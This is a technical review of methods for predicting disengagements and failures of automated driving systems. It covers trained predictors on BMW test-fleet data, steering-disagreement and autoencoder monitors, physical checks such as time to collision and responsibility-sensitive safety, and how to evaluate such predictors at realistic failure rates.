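Kuhn plotted heat maps to show which parts of an image most influenced each network's prediction. In two failure examples, the most influential regions for ResNet50 were a traffic light, the car in front and another car that was cutting in. For AlexNet, they were scattered over areas with no obvious relevance, although it classified the same examples correctly. Such maps are a reasonable check that a network is responding to the road, but they don't explain its prediction. Cars in front also strongly influenced the predictions in examples that the networks classified as successes, so a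 highlighted car is compatible with either result. Kuhn shows only four examples, all of which were classified correctly.

The image predictor still depends on speed. Among the sequences it classified correctly, the car was again moving much more slowly in the failures than in the successes. Kuhn suggests that the network has learned how much consecutive images typically differ in each group, and that it makes mistakes when a car's speed produces unusually large or small differences. A moving camera shifts the whole scene, so difference images roughly indicate the car's speed even though the predictor isn't given it. The image predictor tended to classify sequences with larger steering movements as successes, while the motion predictor predicted success mostly at small steering angles. Since the two predictors make different errors, combining them should help.

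### Planned trajectories

Motion data describe what the car has done, images show what is around it, and a planned trajectory describes how the driving system is set to move the car next.

The most important step is to compare successive plans. In the BMW data, plans are a tenth of a second apart, as are the points within each plan, so the 20th point of one plan and the 19th point of the next refer to the same instant. If the first plan puts the car two metres to the left of its lane at that instant and the next puts it back in the lane, the planned position has shifted by two metres while the car has moved only about a metre along the road. When the situation is clear, successive plans largely coincide. Large and repeated changes, as in Kuhn's example of the unidentified obstacle, suggest that the planner has found no stable solution, even if the car is still driving straight ahead.

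For example, seven seconds before the takeover in one of Kuhn's recordings, the car planned to move to the left side of the road. It stayed on the right, and each new plan proposed a sharper turn to complete the lane change. The last plan was to stop, and at that point the safety driver took over. In another recording, the planner repeatedly tried to change lanes to the left before abandoning the maneuver. Kuhn chose these examples to make the difference visible, and he notes that plans can also change a lot in ordinary traffic, for instance when an object suddenly appears.

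For a broader comparison, Kuhn calculated the curvature and length of every plan. Curvature is based on the angles between consecutive segments, and a plan with 30 points has 28 such angles. It stayed at around 25° in uneventful drives and averaged more than 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. Kuhn's formula takes the mean of the 28 angles, but he also describes the result as their sum. A sum is more plausible, since a mean of 25° would add up to 700°, or almost two full circles in three seconds.

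The average plan was 34.2 metres long in uneventful drives and 30.9 metres in failure sequences. Every plan covers three seconds, so plan length is largely another measure of speed, and these averages correspond to planned speeds of about 41 and 37 km/h.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) offers some support for the link between sharp plans and failures from another driving system, Baidu's open-source Apollo. In simulations, Apollo's planner tended to produce sharper evasive trajectories when another vehicle encroached on its lane, and most of Apollo's failures were collisions.

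However, a sharp plan isn't the same as a changing plan. A car that turns calmly at a junction can have a strongly curved plan that hardly varies from one step to the next. Kuhn's comparison of several classifiers gives a better idea of how much the changes matter:

| Classifier | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Curvature and length of one plan | 0.719 |
| LSTM | Curvature and length over three seconds | 0.779 |
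| LSTM | All points of all plans over three seconds | 0.872 |

A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, and here it sees one plan at a time. Adding the sequence improves the result, which is consistent with changing plans being a warning sign, but Kuhn also changed the type of classifier in the same step. Giving the network the complete plans improves the result much more. Complete plans include the changes between plans, but also the planned speed, the direction of a turn and any planned stop. The network could be using any of these, so the results are consistent with the idea of disagreement over time but don't prove it.

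The full trajectory predictor takes 1,800 numbers per sample as input (30 plans with 30 points and two coordinates each). It resembles the motion predictor but has larger layers and about ten times as many weights. Before training, Kuhn rotated the plans so that the car's latest driving direction was the same in every sample. Without this step, the network might have learned that the car tends to fail when it drives north, just because a difficult junction lay in that direction.

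Some of the original recordings contained no plans, so Kuhn added another month of driving and extracted 2,624 disengagements. On this data set, the trajectory predictor reached an accuracy of 79.6% and an AUROC of 0.872, slightly better than the motion predictor's 78.8% and 0.852. The trajectory predictor was better when the disengagement was at least three seconds away. After that, the motion predictor was slightly better because the trouble had begun to affect the car's movement.

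Kuhn found no clear pattern in the trajectory predictor's mistakes. Average speed and steering angle were nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions, though both fluctuated more when the predictor was wrong. The trajectory predictor seems to rely less on low speed than the other two do.

### Combining the three predictors

Kuhn combines the predictors by averaging their probabilities with equal weights:

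*P* = (*P*ₘₒₜᵢₒₙ + *P*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ + *P*ₜᵣₐⱼ) / 3.

He then applies the same three-second smoothing as before. Suppose the car is moving slowly in a harmless traffic queue. The motion predictor might give 0.7 because of the low speed, while the image predictor gives 0.2 and the trajectory predictor 0.3. The average is 0.4, which is too low to trigger a warning. Averaging helps here because the predictors make different mistakes, and it would not help if all three equated low speed with failure.

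The combined predictor averages three probabilities, so one very high value can be enough for a warning if the other two are not too low. For example, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3 average to 0.52, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Kuhn's statement that a warning requires a consistently high probability from more than one predictor is therefore only roughly right.

The alternative is early fusion, in which one network receives all the inputs. It could learn patterns that no single input reveals, such as a car that keeps accelerating although the road ahead is blocked. Averaging cannot do this, since each predictor reaches its result separately. Kuhn still preferred averaging, partly because he expected a joint network to rely on the images, its best input, and make little use of the others. Averaging also lets engineers add another input without retraining everything, and it shows which predictor caused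 a warning, which might help a remote operator who has to assess the situation quickly.

On the data set with 2,624 disengagements, all possible combinations gave the following results:

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion + trajectories | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
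| Motion + images | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Images + trajectories | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Combining the predictors for images, trajectories and motion signals gives the highest accuracy and is still fast enough to run ten times a second. But images and trajectories alone reach the same AUROC. Adding motion signals raises accuracy by only 0.3 points, or one or two of the roughly 525 test sequences. Kuhn also tried weighting the predictors by performance, which did not improve accuracy.

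The row for motion and images matters more for predicting failures without access to the driving system, because this pair uses only outside signals and comes within one point of the full combination. Adding trajectories to images helps about as much as adding motion, so one of the two is enough. A supplier or regulator could therefore fit a car with a camera and a motion sensor, ignore its planner and lose very little performance, at least on this data set. It would still need to know when the system had disengaged to obtain the training labels.

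The combined predictor still misses about 10% of disengagements, and Kuhn found no pattern in these cases. He thinks some are impossible to predict. For example, a pedestrian can step into the road without warning, and a predictor can at most recognise a place where people often cross.

### Four publications with different inputs

The Munich group published several versions with different inputs and data, so their figures are not directly comparable, although people often cite them as if they came from one system.

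In their October 2020 conference paper, Kuhn and colleagues used vehicle state and the number of detected objects, with recordings from three months of driving. They reported an accuracy of more than 80% up to seven seconds ahead. The thesis version uses five motion signals without the object count, and its accuracy is 78.2% on recordings from six months. The object count may have helped, since it roughly indicates how crowded a scene is, but the change of data could also explain the difference.

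Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) averaged the outputs of a motion predictor and an image predictor in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*. They reported more than 85% accuracy seven seconds ahead, with a 20% false positive rate. The university's announcement is based on this version, which does not use planned trajectories. The article also appeared in a journal issue dated May 2022, so some references give that year.

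*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a conference paper by Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), next used trajectories as the input. Its summary reports an improvement of more than 3% over earlier methods that use small amounts of data per moment. The thesis reports an improvement of about 2% over the motion predictor. Only the thesis combines all three inputs, and that combination reaches an accuracy of 89.1%.

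### Predictors from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on ordinary cars raises doubts about how much a predictor can learn from the moments before a takeover. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from privately owned cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Nearly all the takeovers involved openpilot, an open-source system that owners install themselves. The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers by drivers in 162 hours of recordings, and test drivers do not appear in the training data.

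A predictor in this benchmark receives data from five seconds of driving and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. Wang and colleagues defined two versions of this task. In the detection task, the data include the driver's use of the brake, accelerator and steering wheel. In the anticipation task, they withheld those signals and ended each sample that preceded a takeover at least one second before the driver began to act.

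Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of warnings that are justified, and the curve shows how it changes as the predictor catches more takeovers. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its area under the precision-recall curve depends on the data and is about equal to the share of samples that precede a takeover.

| Task | Guessing | Decision-tree predictor | Best predictor |
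|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, with driver inputs | 0.120 | 0.479 | 0.514 |
| Anticipation, without driver inputs | 0.035 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The decision-tree predictor uses simple statistics of the vehicle signals, such as their mean and slope. It did about four times as well as guessing in the detection task, but only 1.6 times as well in the anticipation task. Most of its apparent skill came from signals recorded as the driver took over. Neither adding video of the road and the driver nor extending the recordings to 30 or 60 seconds helped much. With a limit of one false alarm per hour, the best detection model caught 28% of takeovers, while the anticipation models caught at most 2%.

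Wang and colleagues also compared their decision trees with openpilot's own estimate of whether it is about to disengage. On the recordings that included this estimate, the decision trees scored 0.771 in the detection task and openpilot's estimate scored 0.293. This is weak evidence for outside prediction as an early warning, because only five test drives were available and the decision trees could see the driver's inputs.

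*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to intervene before the system disengaged. If drivers in the BMW recordings also intervened early, that could explain part of the motion predictor's improvement shortly before a disengagement.

The Munich results at seven seconds need another explanation, and part of it is probably that Kuhn's predictors have an easier task. A BATON predictor has to identify the few seconds before a takeover, so it must recognise the right moment as well as the right kind of place. Kuhn's predictors only have to distinguish a sequence that ends in a takeover from one taken from uneventful driving. Recognising a busy junction helps a lot with that, even if the predictor cannot tell when the takeover will come.

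The takeovers also differ, because people who drive with assistance often take over to turn off, change lanes or stop at a red light, and a road-facing camera can't show where they want to go. Of the 16,446 takeovers in Wang and Zhou's collection, only 6,206 remained after they removed such planned manoeuvres and unclear cases. BATON's poor anticipation scores are therefore a good reason to doubt that motion and video can predict when an ordinary driver will take over, but the same signals might still identify places where a driving system is likely to fail.

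Wang and Zhou had more success with a narrower question: whether an assisted car is closing in on the vehicle ahead in a way that a human driver would not. They used looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car that approaches another at 5 metres per second from 25 metres away has a looming value of 0.2 per second and would hit it in five seconds at that closing speed.

One study fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver had taken over and continued to follow the same vehicle. It then used the model to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting position as the assisted car, with the vehicle ahead moving as it did in the recording. A disengagement was more likely to follow when the real car produced more looming than the simulated human. The comparison cases came from the same drives and had similar starting speeds, so slow cars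 or difficult routes alone cannot explain the result. The main analysis also excluded cases in which the driver acted before the gap began to close. The method applies only when there is a vehicle ahead to follow, and the association doesn't show how many false alarms a warning based on it would cause.

Engineers can understand looming, but a single variable may not be enough to predict failures in other situations. In the Apollo simulations, the researchers varied tests that had gone well and checked which encounters with other vehicles then led to failures. For each scenario, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. The classifiers could often identify the dangerous encounters, though these rarely had one extreme value that set them apart. In one scenario, failures occurred at distances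 of up to 84 metres when the relative speed was moderate. In another, they occurred even when the time to collision was more than 30 seconds, so a rule that warns only when a collision is a few seconds away would have missed them.

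## Methods that need no record of past failures

BMW's test fleet took six months to record the disengagements that Kuhn used for training. A company with a new driving system has no such record, and one that has just replaced its planner has a record of the old system's failures. Engineers can still build a monitor from a second driving model, recordings of normal driving, or the physics of moving vehicles. Each method relies on an assumption about what comes before a failure and misses failures where that assumption is wrong.

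### Disagreement with a second driver

When two separately trained driving models steer the same way, the situation is probably easy. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they treated as a black box. They trained a neural network to choose a steering angle from front-camera video, using 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas with Autopilot in control. The network was trained on stretches in which Autopilot kept its lane, so it learned to copy Autopilot's normal behaviour and was less independent than a second driver ought to be.

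To measure disagreement, they limited both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, divided them by 10, and added up the differences over one second of video:

*D* = Σ |*s*₁(*i*) − *s*₂(*i*)|, for *i* = 1 to 30 frames.

The best threshold was *D* = 10. A steady difference of 3.4 degrees is enough to reach it, since 30 × 0.34 = 10.2.

The data contained 6,500 disengagements, started by either the driver or Autopilot. The main result is 90.4%, which the paper's abstract describes as the share of challenging disengagements that the method predicted. The main text describes it as accuracy, meaning the share of one-second windows classified correctly, with windows sampled evenly from the periods around disengagements and from other driving. The calculation matches the main text's description, because it subtracts an average error rate of 9.6% from 100%.

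Each disengagement period runs from five seconds before the disengagement to one second after it. The human is already steering in the last second, so about a sixth of the "disengagement" material was recorded after the takeover. The output of a network that imitates Autopilot will often differ from what a person does just after grabbing the wheel.

Kuhn rebuilt the method for the BMW recordings. He trained the same type of steering network on the uneventful sequences and used the difference between its predictions and the car's actual steering as the risk score. The AUROC was 0.578 and the accuracy 56.6%, barely better than guessing. Inaccurate steering predictions don't seem to explain this result, because the network's average error of 1.2 was close to the 1.1 that Fridman and colleagues achieved with much more data.

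Kuhn's explanation is that differences between two models don't necessarily indicate failures. This is also true of the Teslas, so the type of road probably matters more. By Kuhn's account, the Tesla recordings come from highways, where the lane largely determines the steering angle, and a difference of a few degrees suggests that one of the two models has lost the lane. At a city junction, turning left and driving straight on can both be correct, and a network that receives only camera images has no information about the route. Many urban failures also involve no steering error, as when the Autoware van accelerated towards a bus while heading in the right direction.

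Timing also contributes to the difference, because the BMW test began seven seconds before the takeover and included nothing after it. Separate results for the highway part of the BMW recordings would show how much the roads contribute, but Kuhn reports only a combined result.

Even on suitable roads, the method misses errors that both models make. Fridman and colleagues measured this in a side experiment with two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. ResNet-50 misclassified 25.2% of the photographs. If a person had correctly labelled every photograph on which the two networks disagreed, 10.7% would still have been wrong, because both networks had given the same wrong answer. About 42% of ResNet-50's mistakes would therefore have gone undetected. A steering network that learned from the driving system's own behaviour may well share even more of that system's mistakes.

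### Unfamiliar camera images

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too small to hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images. A network trained only on sunny roads rebuilds a sunny road well but a snowstorm badly. The size of the difference between the original and rebuilt images therefore indicates how unfamiliar the original is, and this method needs no recorded failures.

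Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this error in a monitor called SelfOracle. For an image *x* and its reconstruction *x′*, the error is the average squared difference over all pixels and colour channels:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*x* − *x′*)²,

where *W* and *H* are the image's width and height in pixels and *C* is the number of colour channels. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The threshold follows from the share of false alarms that the engineer will accept. In their example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15 / 392 = 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of normal images puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over several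 images so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

The tests took place in a driving simulator, where three steering networks had learned to follow the road in good conditions. Stocco and colleagues then added darkness, rain, snow and fog. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. They compared several ways of reconstructing the image, each with its threshold set for 5% false alarms in normal driving:

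| Reconstruction method | AUROC | Failures flagged | False positive rate, added weather or darkness | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 12% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 11% | 30% |
| LSTM predicting the current image from earlier ones | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 31% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 19% |

The paper's introduction reports that SelfOracle catches 77% of failures with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its detailed results give a false alarm rate of 4.6% at the threshold that catches 77%. A stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate to 0.2%, but SelfOracle then catches only 56% of failures.

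The LSTM's AUROC is almost as high as the variational autoencoder's, so it ranks dangerous and harmless windows almost as well. But it flags only 10% of failures, compared with the autoencoder's 77%, because its error rarely exceeds the threshold derived from normal driving. Normal recordings are enough to train such a monitor, but checking whether its threshold is useful requires at least a few failures, which can be simulated.

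The last column shows that unfamiliar images aren't always dangerous. The variational autoencoder raised 1,432 alarms, and no crash or road departure followed 1,027 of them. Light fog can change nearly every pixel of an image while the edge of the road remains easy to follow, and SelfOracle has no information about how well the driving network handles fog. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) criticises the method mainly because its only connection to the driving network is that both learned from the same images. Two driving networks with the same training images would get the same alarms in the rain, even if one drove well and the other went off the road. Because the monitor has to learn from the same images as the driving network, an outsider needs the manufacturer's training data, or something very similar, to build it.

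SelfOracle predicted failures up to six seconds ahead, and its performance fell only slightly as the lead time grew. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually and affected much of the track. The monitor could therefore detect heavy rain long before the bend where the car eventually left the road.

An autoencoder typically misses dangerous events in familiar settings. If it was trained on city traffic, it reconstructs a crowded junction with little error, although many takeovers happen there. It can also miss small objects, because the error is an average over the whole image. If a fallen motorcyclist fills 1% of the image, with an error of 0.30 there and the usual 0.038 elsewhere, the average is 0.99 × 0.038 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.041, well below the threshold of 0.056.

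### Time to collision and safe distances

Physical checks use measured positions and speeds, and their thresholds have a meaning in metres or seconds even if nothing has ever gone wrong. The most common is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. For a car following another vehicle,

time to collision = *d* / (*v*ᵣ − *v*𝒇),

where *d* is the gap, *v*ᵣ the speed of the rear vehicle and *v*𝒇 the speed of the front one. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. This is the inverse of looming, the measure that Wang and Zhou used to study driver takeovers.

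If both vehicles travel at the same speed, they never meet, so the formula gives no warning, however close they are. Two cars travelling 10 metres apart at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) would pass the check, although the rear driver could do little to avoid a collision if the front car braked.

Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that researchers at Mobileye published in 2017, covers this case. It assumes that the front car may brake as hard as possible at any moment, and that the rear car reacts late and brakes more gently. The minimum gap is

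*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*𝒇² / 2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and *B* the front car's hardest braking. With illustrative values of *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, two cars at 20 metres per second need a gap of

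10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

The 10-metre gap is therefore far too short. The required gap depends heavily on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. If it can only be relied on to brake at 4 metres per second squared, perhaps on a wet road, the required gap grows to about 40 metres. A cautious assumption about braking produces many warnings in dense traffic, where people routinely drive closer than that.

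Both formulas also work only if the system has detected the other vehicle. When the Autoware van's software lost track of the bus ahead, a check using the same list of objects would have missed it too. Radar or lidar with its own simple processing could still have measured the distance to the bus.

Other failures involve no imminent collision. The Autoware van got stuck behind stationary vehicles, and time to collision is undefined when neither vehicle is moving. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget. In 108 runs per method, monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, as expected, because the faults were meant to leave the driving itself safe. Missions succeeded in 40% to 48% of runs with such monitors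 and in 44% without any. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the success rate to 73%. Physical checks therefore need extra rules to detect this type of failure.

### Checking the planned trajectory

Time to collision uses current speeds, so it warns late if a car is about to turn into someone's path. The car's planned trajectory shows the turn in advance. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, Argus, that combines the plan with a forecast of what other road users will do, and tests it in the CARLA driving simulator.

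Argus uses the planned acceleration and steering to calculate the car's positions over the next three seconds. A separate perception network locates other road users in the camera images. To predict their positions, Argus keeps each vehicle's current acceleration and steering constant, and each pedestrian's speed and direction. Because these predictions become less accurate further ahead, Argus gradually enlarges the box around each vehicle, up to 130% of the original size for its own car and 200% for others. Overlapping boxes indicate a possible collision.

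Argus ignores a predicted collision that has moved further into the future since the previous check, because this suggests that the driving system is already avoiding it. When enough recent checks have found a hazard (four out of five in the main tests), a simpler planner takes control, steers around obstacles and hands control back once the driving system's plans have looked safe for a while. Other rules cover missed stop signals and cars that have come to a standstill with no stop signal nearby. The standstill rule would have helped the Autoware van, though a car in a long traffic queue also fits its definition.

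Across three end-to-end driving systems, Argus took over before an average of 94% of violations (recall 0.942), and 64% of its takeovers were necessary (precision 0.639). A takeover counted as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. This definition is awkward for a monitor that intervenes, because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would make it count as necessary.

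Wang, Lu and colleagues also repeated the tests with exact positions from the simulator instead of camera-based perception. Recall rose to 0.970, so about half of the misses came from perception errors. Precision rose only to 0.691, so most of the unnecessary takeovers have another cause, probably the crude forecasts and enlarged boxes. In a small test on ten routes, leaving the boxes at their original size reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.67, while making them even larger reduced precision from 0.67 to 0.43.

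The paper also reports that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations. This is the unweighted average of six figures, the reductions in collisions, missed stop signals and standstills per kilometre on each of two sets of routes. Collisions fell by 51% on the larger set, which suggests that escaping a hazard is harder than detecting it.

Argus also improved Apollo, which has a quite different architecture. This supports the claim that the method carries over between systems. It still needs access to the planned trajectory, and it does not cover sensor faults or delays in the vehicle's controls. In those cases, the plan can be safe even though the car isn't following it.

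### Pairing monitors in the Connected Dependability Cage

Since these methods miss different things, engineers can combine them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two monitors for a car's perception software. The function monitor calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Within this zone, it compares the objects reported by separate camera and lidar models, including their type, distance and dimensions, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed fixed limits. It ignores objects outside the zone, which avoids alarms about distant cars that only one sensor can see. The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to look for unfamiliar content in the camera images.

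Aslam and colleagues tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera model detected a truck and the lidar model detected no vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, the monitor could find the contradiction but could not use a majority vote to decide which model was right. Stopping was still sensible because the box was a real obstacle.

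In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on this recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm in the same scene, although the person was in just as much danger. Once a scene is familiar, an anomaly monitor no longer provides any protection, and safety depends on the driving system responding correctly.

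Aslam and colleagues reported no error rates for these demonstrations. Their design also includes a backup that finds objects by fitting simple shapes to lidar points, but they did not test the switch to it.

### Choosing by the number of recorded failures

With no recorded failures, physical checks are the best place to start, preferably using a sensor that the driving system's perception doesn't depend on. Adding an autoencoder helps detect weather or surroundings missing from the training data. Since most of SelfOracle's alarms were false, its output is better suited to slowing the car or saving a recording than to emergency braking. A second steering network is useful mainly for lane keeping on highways. Simulated failures can provide a first test of the thresholds, and each real takeover adds to the failure record.

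A few dozen failures are too few to train an image network, but engineers can use them to check whether a threshold is badly wrong, as it was for SelfOracle's LSTM. They don't allow fine comparisons. If a monitor caught 24 of the Autoware van's 30 takeovers, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 92%. With a few hundred failures, engineers could try a small classifier that combines time to collision, reconstruction error and steering disagreement. It would have far fewer weights to learn than a network trained on raw images. There is little direct evidence for this middle range, so it would be wise to keep some failures aside for testing.

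With thousands of recorded failures to train on, a trained predictor is the better choice for recognising the situations in which a particular system tends to fail. On the same BMW test sequences, Kuhn's motion and image predictors both did far better than steering disagreement. That comparison included neither an autoencoder nor a time-to-collision rule, so it doesn't show that training on failures beats every alternative. Physical checks are still worth keeping, because a car can get too close to another vehicle in a situation unlike any recorded failure.

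## Testing a predictor at realistic failure rates

Kuhn's combined predictor flags 86% of failures seven seconds before a takeover, with a false positive rate just under 15%. He measured both rates on a test set in which half the sequences end in a failure. Failures are much rarer on the road, so the same rates would produce mostly false alarms there.

### From the test set to an hour of driving

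In a test with 100 failure sequences and 100 uneventful ones, the predictor would flag 86 of the failures and 15 of the others. Of its 101 warnings, 85% would be right.

Now suppose the car drives for an hour and fails once. The hour contains 360 windows of ten seconds, and one of them ends in the failure. The predictor has an 86% chance of flagging that window, but it also flags 15% of the other 359, or about 54. The share of flagged windows that precede a failure is

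0.86 / (0.86 + 0.15 × 359) = 0.86 / 54.7 = 1.6%.

For half the warnings to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.86 / 359 = 0.24% while the predictor still caught the same share of failures. This problem doesn't show up in the accuracy, because the predictor classifies about 85% of the windows correctly in both cases.

One failure an hour is a high rate for a mature system. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) lists the disengagement rates that companies claimed for 2018, which range from one an hour for Comma AI, the company behind openpilot, to one in 1,000 miles for Nuro and one in 11,000 miles for Waymo. The lowest rate in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles, or about one in 13,000 miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). These rates depend on the roads and the threshold for an automatic disengagement,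 so they give only a rough idea of the range.

| Failure rate | Windows per failure | False positives per failure | Warnings that are right | False positive rate needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 2 | 0.15 | 85% | – |
| One in 8 km (Autoware van, assuming 24 km/h) | 120 | 18 | 4.6% | 0.72% |
| One an hour | 360 | 54 | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| One in 11,000 miles (assuming 30 mph) | 132,000 | 19,800 | 0.004% | 0.0007% |

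These figures count flagged windows, and one alarm can span several of them. Neighbouring windows are correlated, so a car that crawls through a queue for two minutes might set off one long alarm covering twelve windows. The total warning time is easier to interpret. A false positive rate of 15% means about nine minutes of false warnings in every hour. That amounts to 18 false alarms if they typically last 30 seconds, or four or five if they last two minutes.

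Hecker and colleagues calculated how many of their driving model's failures a human would avoid by driving for a given share of the time, such as 25%, with the predictor determining when. By that measure, a driver who took over at every warning from Kuhn's predictor would drive about 15% of the time and avoid 86% of the failures. Taking over at random for the same share of the time would avoid only 15%. The predictor is clearly informative, even though nearly all its warnings would be false.

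### What "seven seconds in advance" means

Each prediction needs three seconds of driving, so Kuhn's ten-second recordings can't be used to test predictions made more than seven seconds before a takeover. The predictor might work just as well 20 seconds ahead or already fail at 12.

Seven seconds is also not the lead time a driver would experience. Lead time starts when a warning switches on, and a recording that begins with the warning already on doesn't show when that happened. On the road, smoothing delays the warning by averaging each prediction with earlier ones. The first prediction in each test sequence avoids this delay because it has no earlier ones.

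The combined predictor's accuracy on failure sequences stays close to 90% from the first prediction to the last. A model that recognises difficult scenes should produce a nearly flat curve like this, whereas the accuracy of one that detects a failure as it develops should rise noticeably as the takeover approaches. At 37 km/h, roughly the average planned speed in the failure sequences, a car covers 72 metres in seven seconds, so the junction where it fails may be in view from the start.

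However, the training also favours a flat curve. Every sample from a failure sequence has the same label, so training doesn't reward the network for giving a higher score one second before the failure than seven seconds before. Running the predictor on the several minutes before each takeover would be more informative. If the score has been high since the car entered the city centre, it mostly identifies city centres. Even a rise in the last 20 seconds could mean only that the car has reached a junction, so the comparison needs matched drives through the same place.

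Recognising difficult places can be useful, for instance when choosing a route, but a map of past takeovers might identify them equally well without a neural network.

### How precise the figures are

The motion predictor flags 80% of failure samples, in a test with 255 failure sequences. If each sequence counts as one independent case, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 255) = 0.025,

so the 95% margin is about ±5 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because several of the failures may come from the same junction or the same drive.

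The test set for the combined predictor contained about 262 uneventful sequences. With that many, a false positive rate of 15% has a margin of error of about ±4 points, or 38 to 69 falsely flagged windows in the example hour. A test of this size also cannot show that a predictor has reached a rate of 0.24%. At that rate, 262 sequences would produce 0.6 false positives on average, so a predictor with a rate several times higher could easily produce none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.24% takes about 1,250 independent uneventful windows with no false positives, and more if any occur.

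Many of the differences between Kuhn's models are smaller than these margins. An accuracy of 84% on all 510 test sequences has a margin of about ±3 points, while two of his image networks differ by 0.1. The ± value he prints next to each accuracy, such as ±0.03 for the combined predictor, is a standard deviation averaged over the time points of the test sequences. It doesn't measure how much the accuracy would change on a new set of drives.

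Because the models share the same test sequences, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. It uses only the sequences on which two models disagree. Suppose model A alone is right on 30 of the 510 sequences and model B alone on 20. A leads by 10 sequences, or 2.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √50 / 510 = 2.7 points. The margin is larger than the lead, so this result isn't enough to say that A is better. Kuhn doesn't report how often his models disagree, so readers can't do this calculation for his results.

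### Keeping training and test data apart

Kuhn doesn't say whether he kept sequences from the same drive together when he split his data. If he separated them, a training sequence and a test sequence could show the same junction in the same rain, an hour apart. An image network could then do well partly by memorizing the location.

Engineers can split the data into training and test sets in several ways, depending on what they want to know. Holding out whole drives shows how well the predictor works on another day on familiar roads, while holding out roads or districts shows whether it has learned anything beyond particular places. For a company that updates its software, the most important test is to train on data from older versions and test on data from the newest, because an update can remove some failures and introduce others. If the result is much worse than on held-out drives, the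 company will need new recordings after each major update.

Evidence from an old version of a driving system loses a lot of its value when there is even slight doubt that the new version is as good. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many miles without a death would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that an automated car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. It starts from 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and uses the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with this belief. The first version then needs 69 million miles. If the company is certain that the next version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The same problem affects a failure predictor whose test results come from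 an older version of the driving system, although these figures concern deaths rather than warnings, and the last one is so high partly because of the pessimistic method.

### Counting alarms on whole drives

A realistic test runs the predictor continuously over complete drives, including parking, queues and waiting at traffic lights. The engineer first has to define what counts as an alarm. For example, an alarm could start when the smoothed score passes the threshold and end once the score has stayed below the threshold for five seconds. It could count as correct if it starts between 2 and 30 seconds before a failure. All other alarms would be false, and the number of false alarms per hour is what matters to a driver or remote operator.

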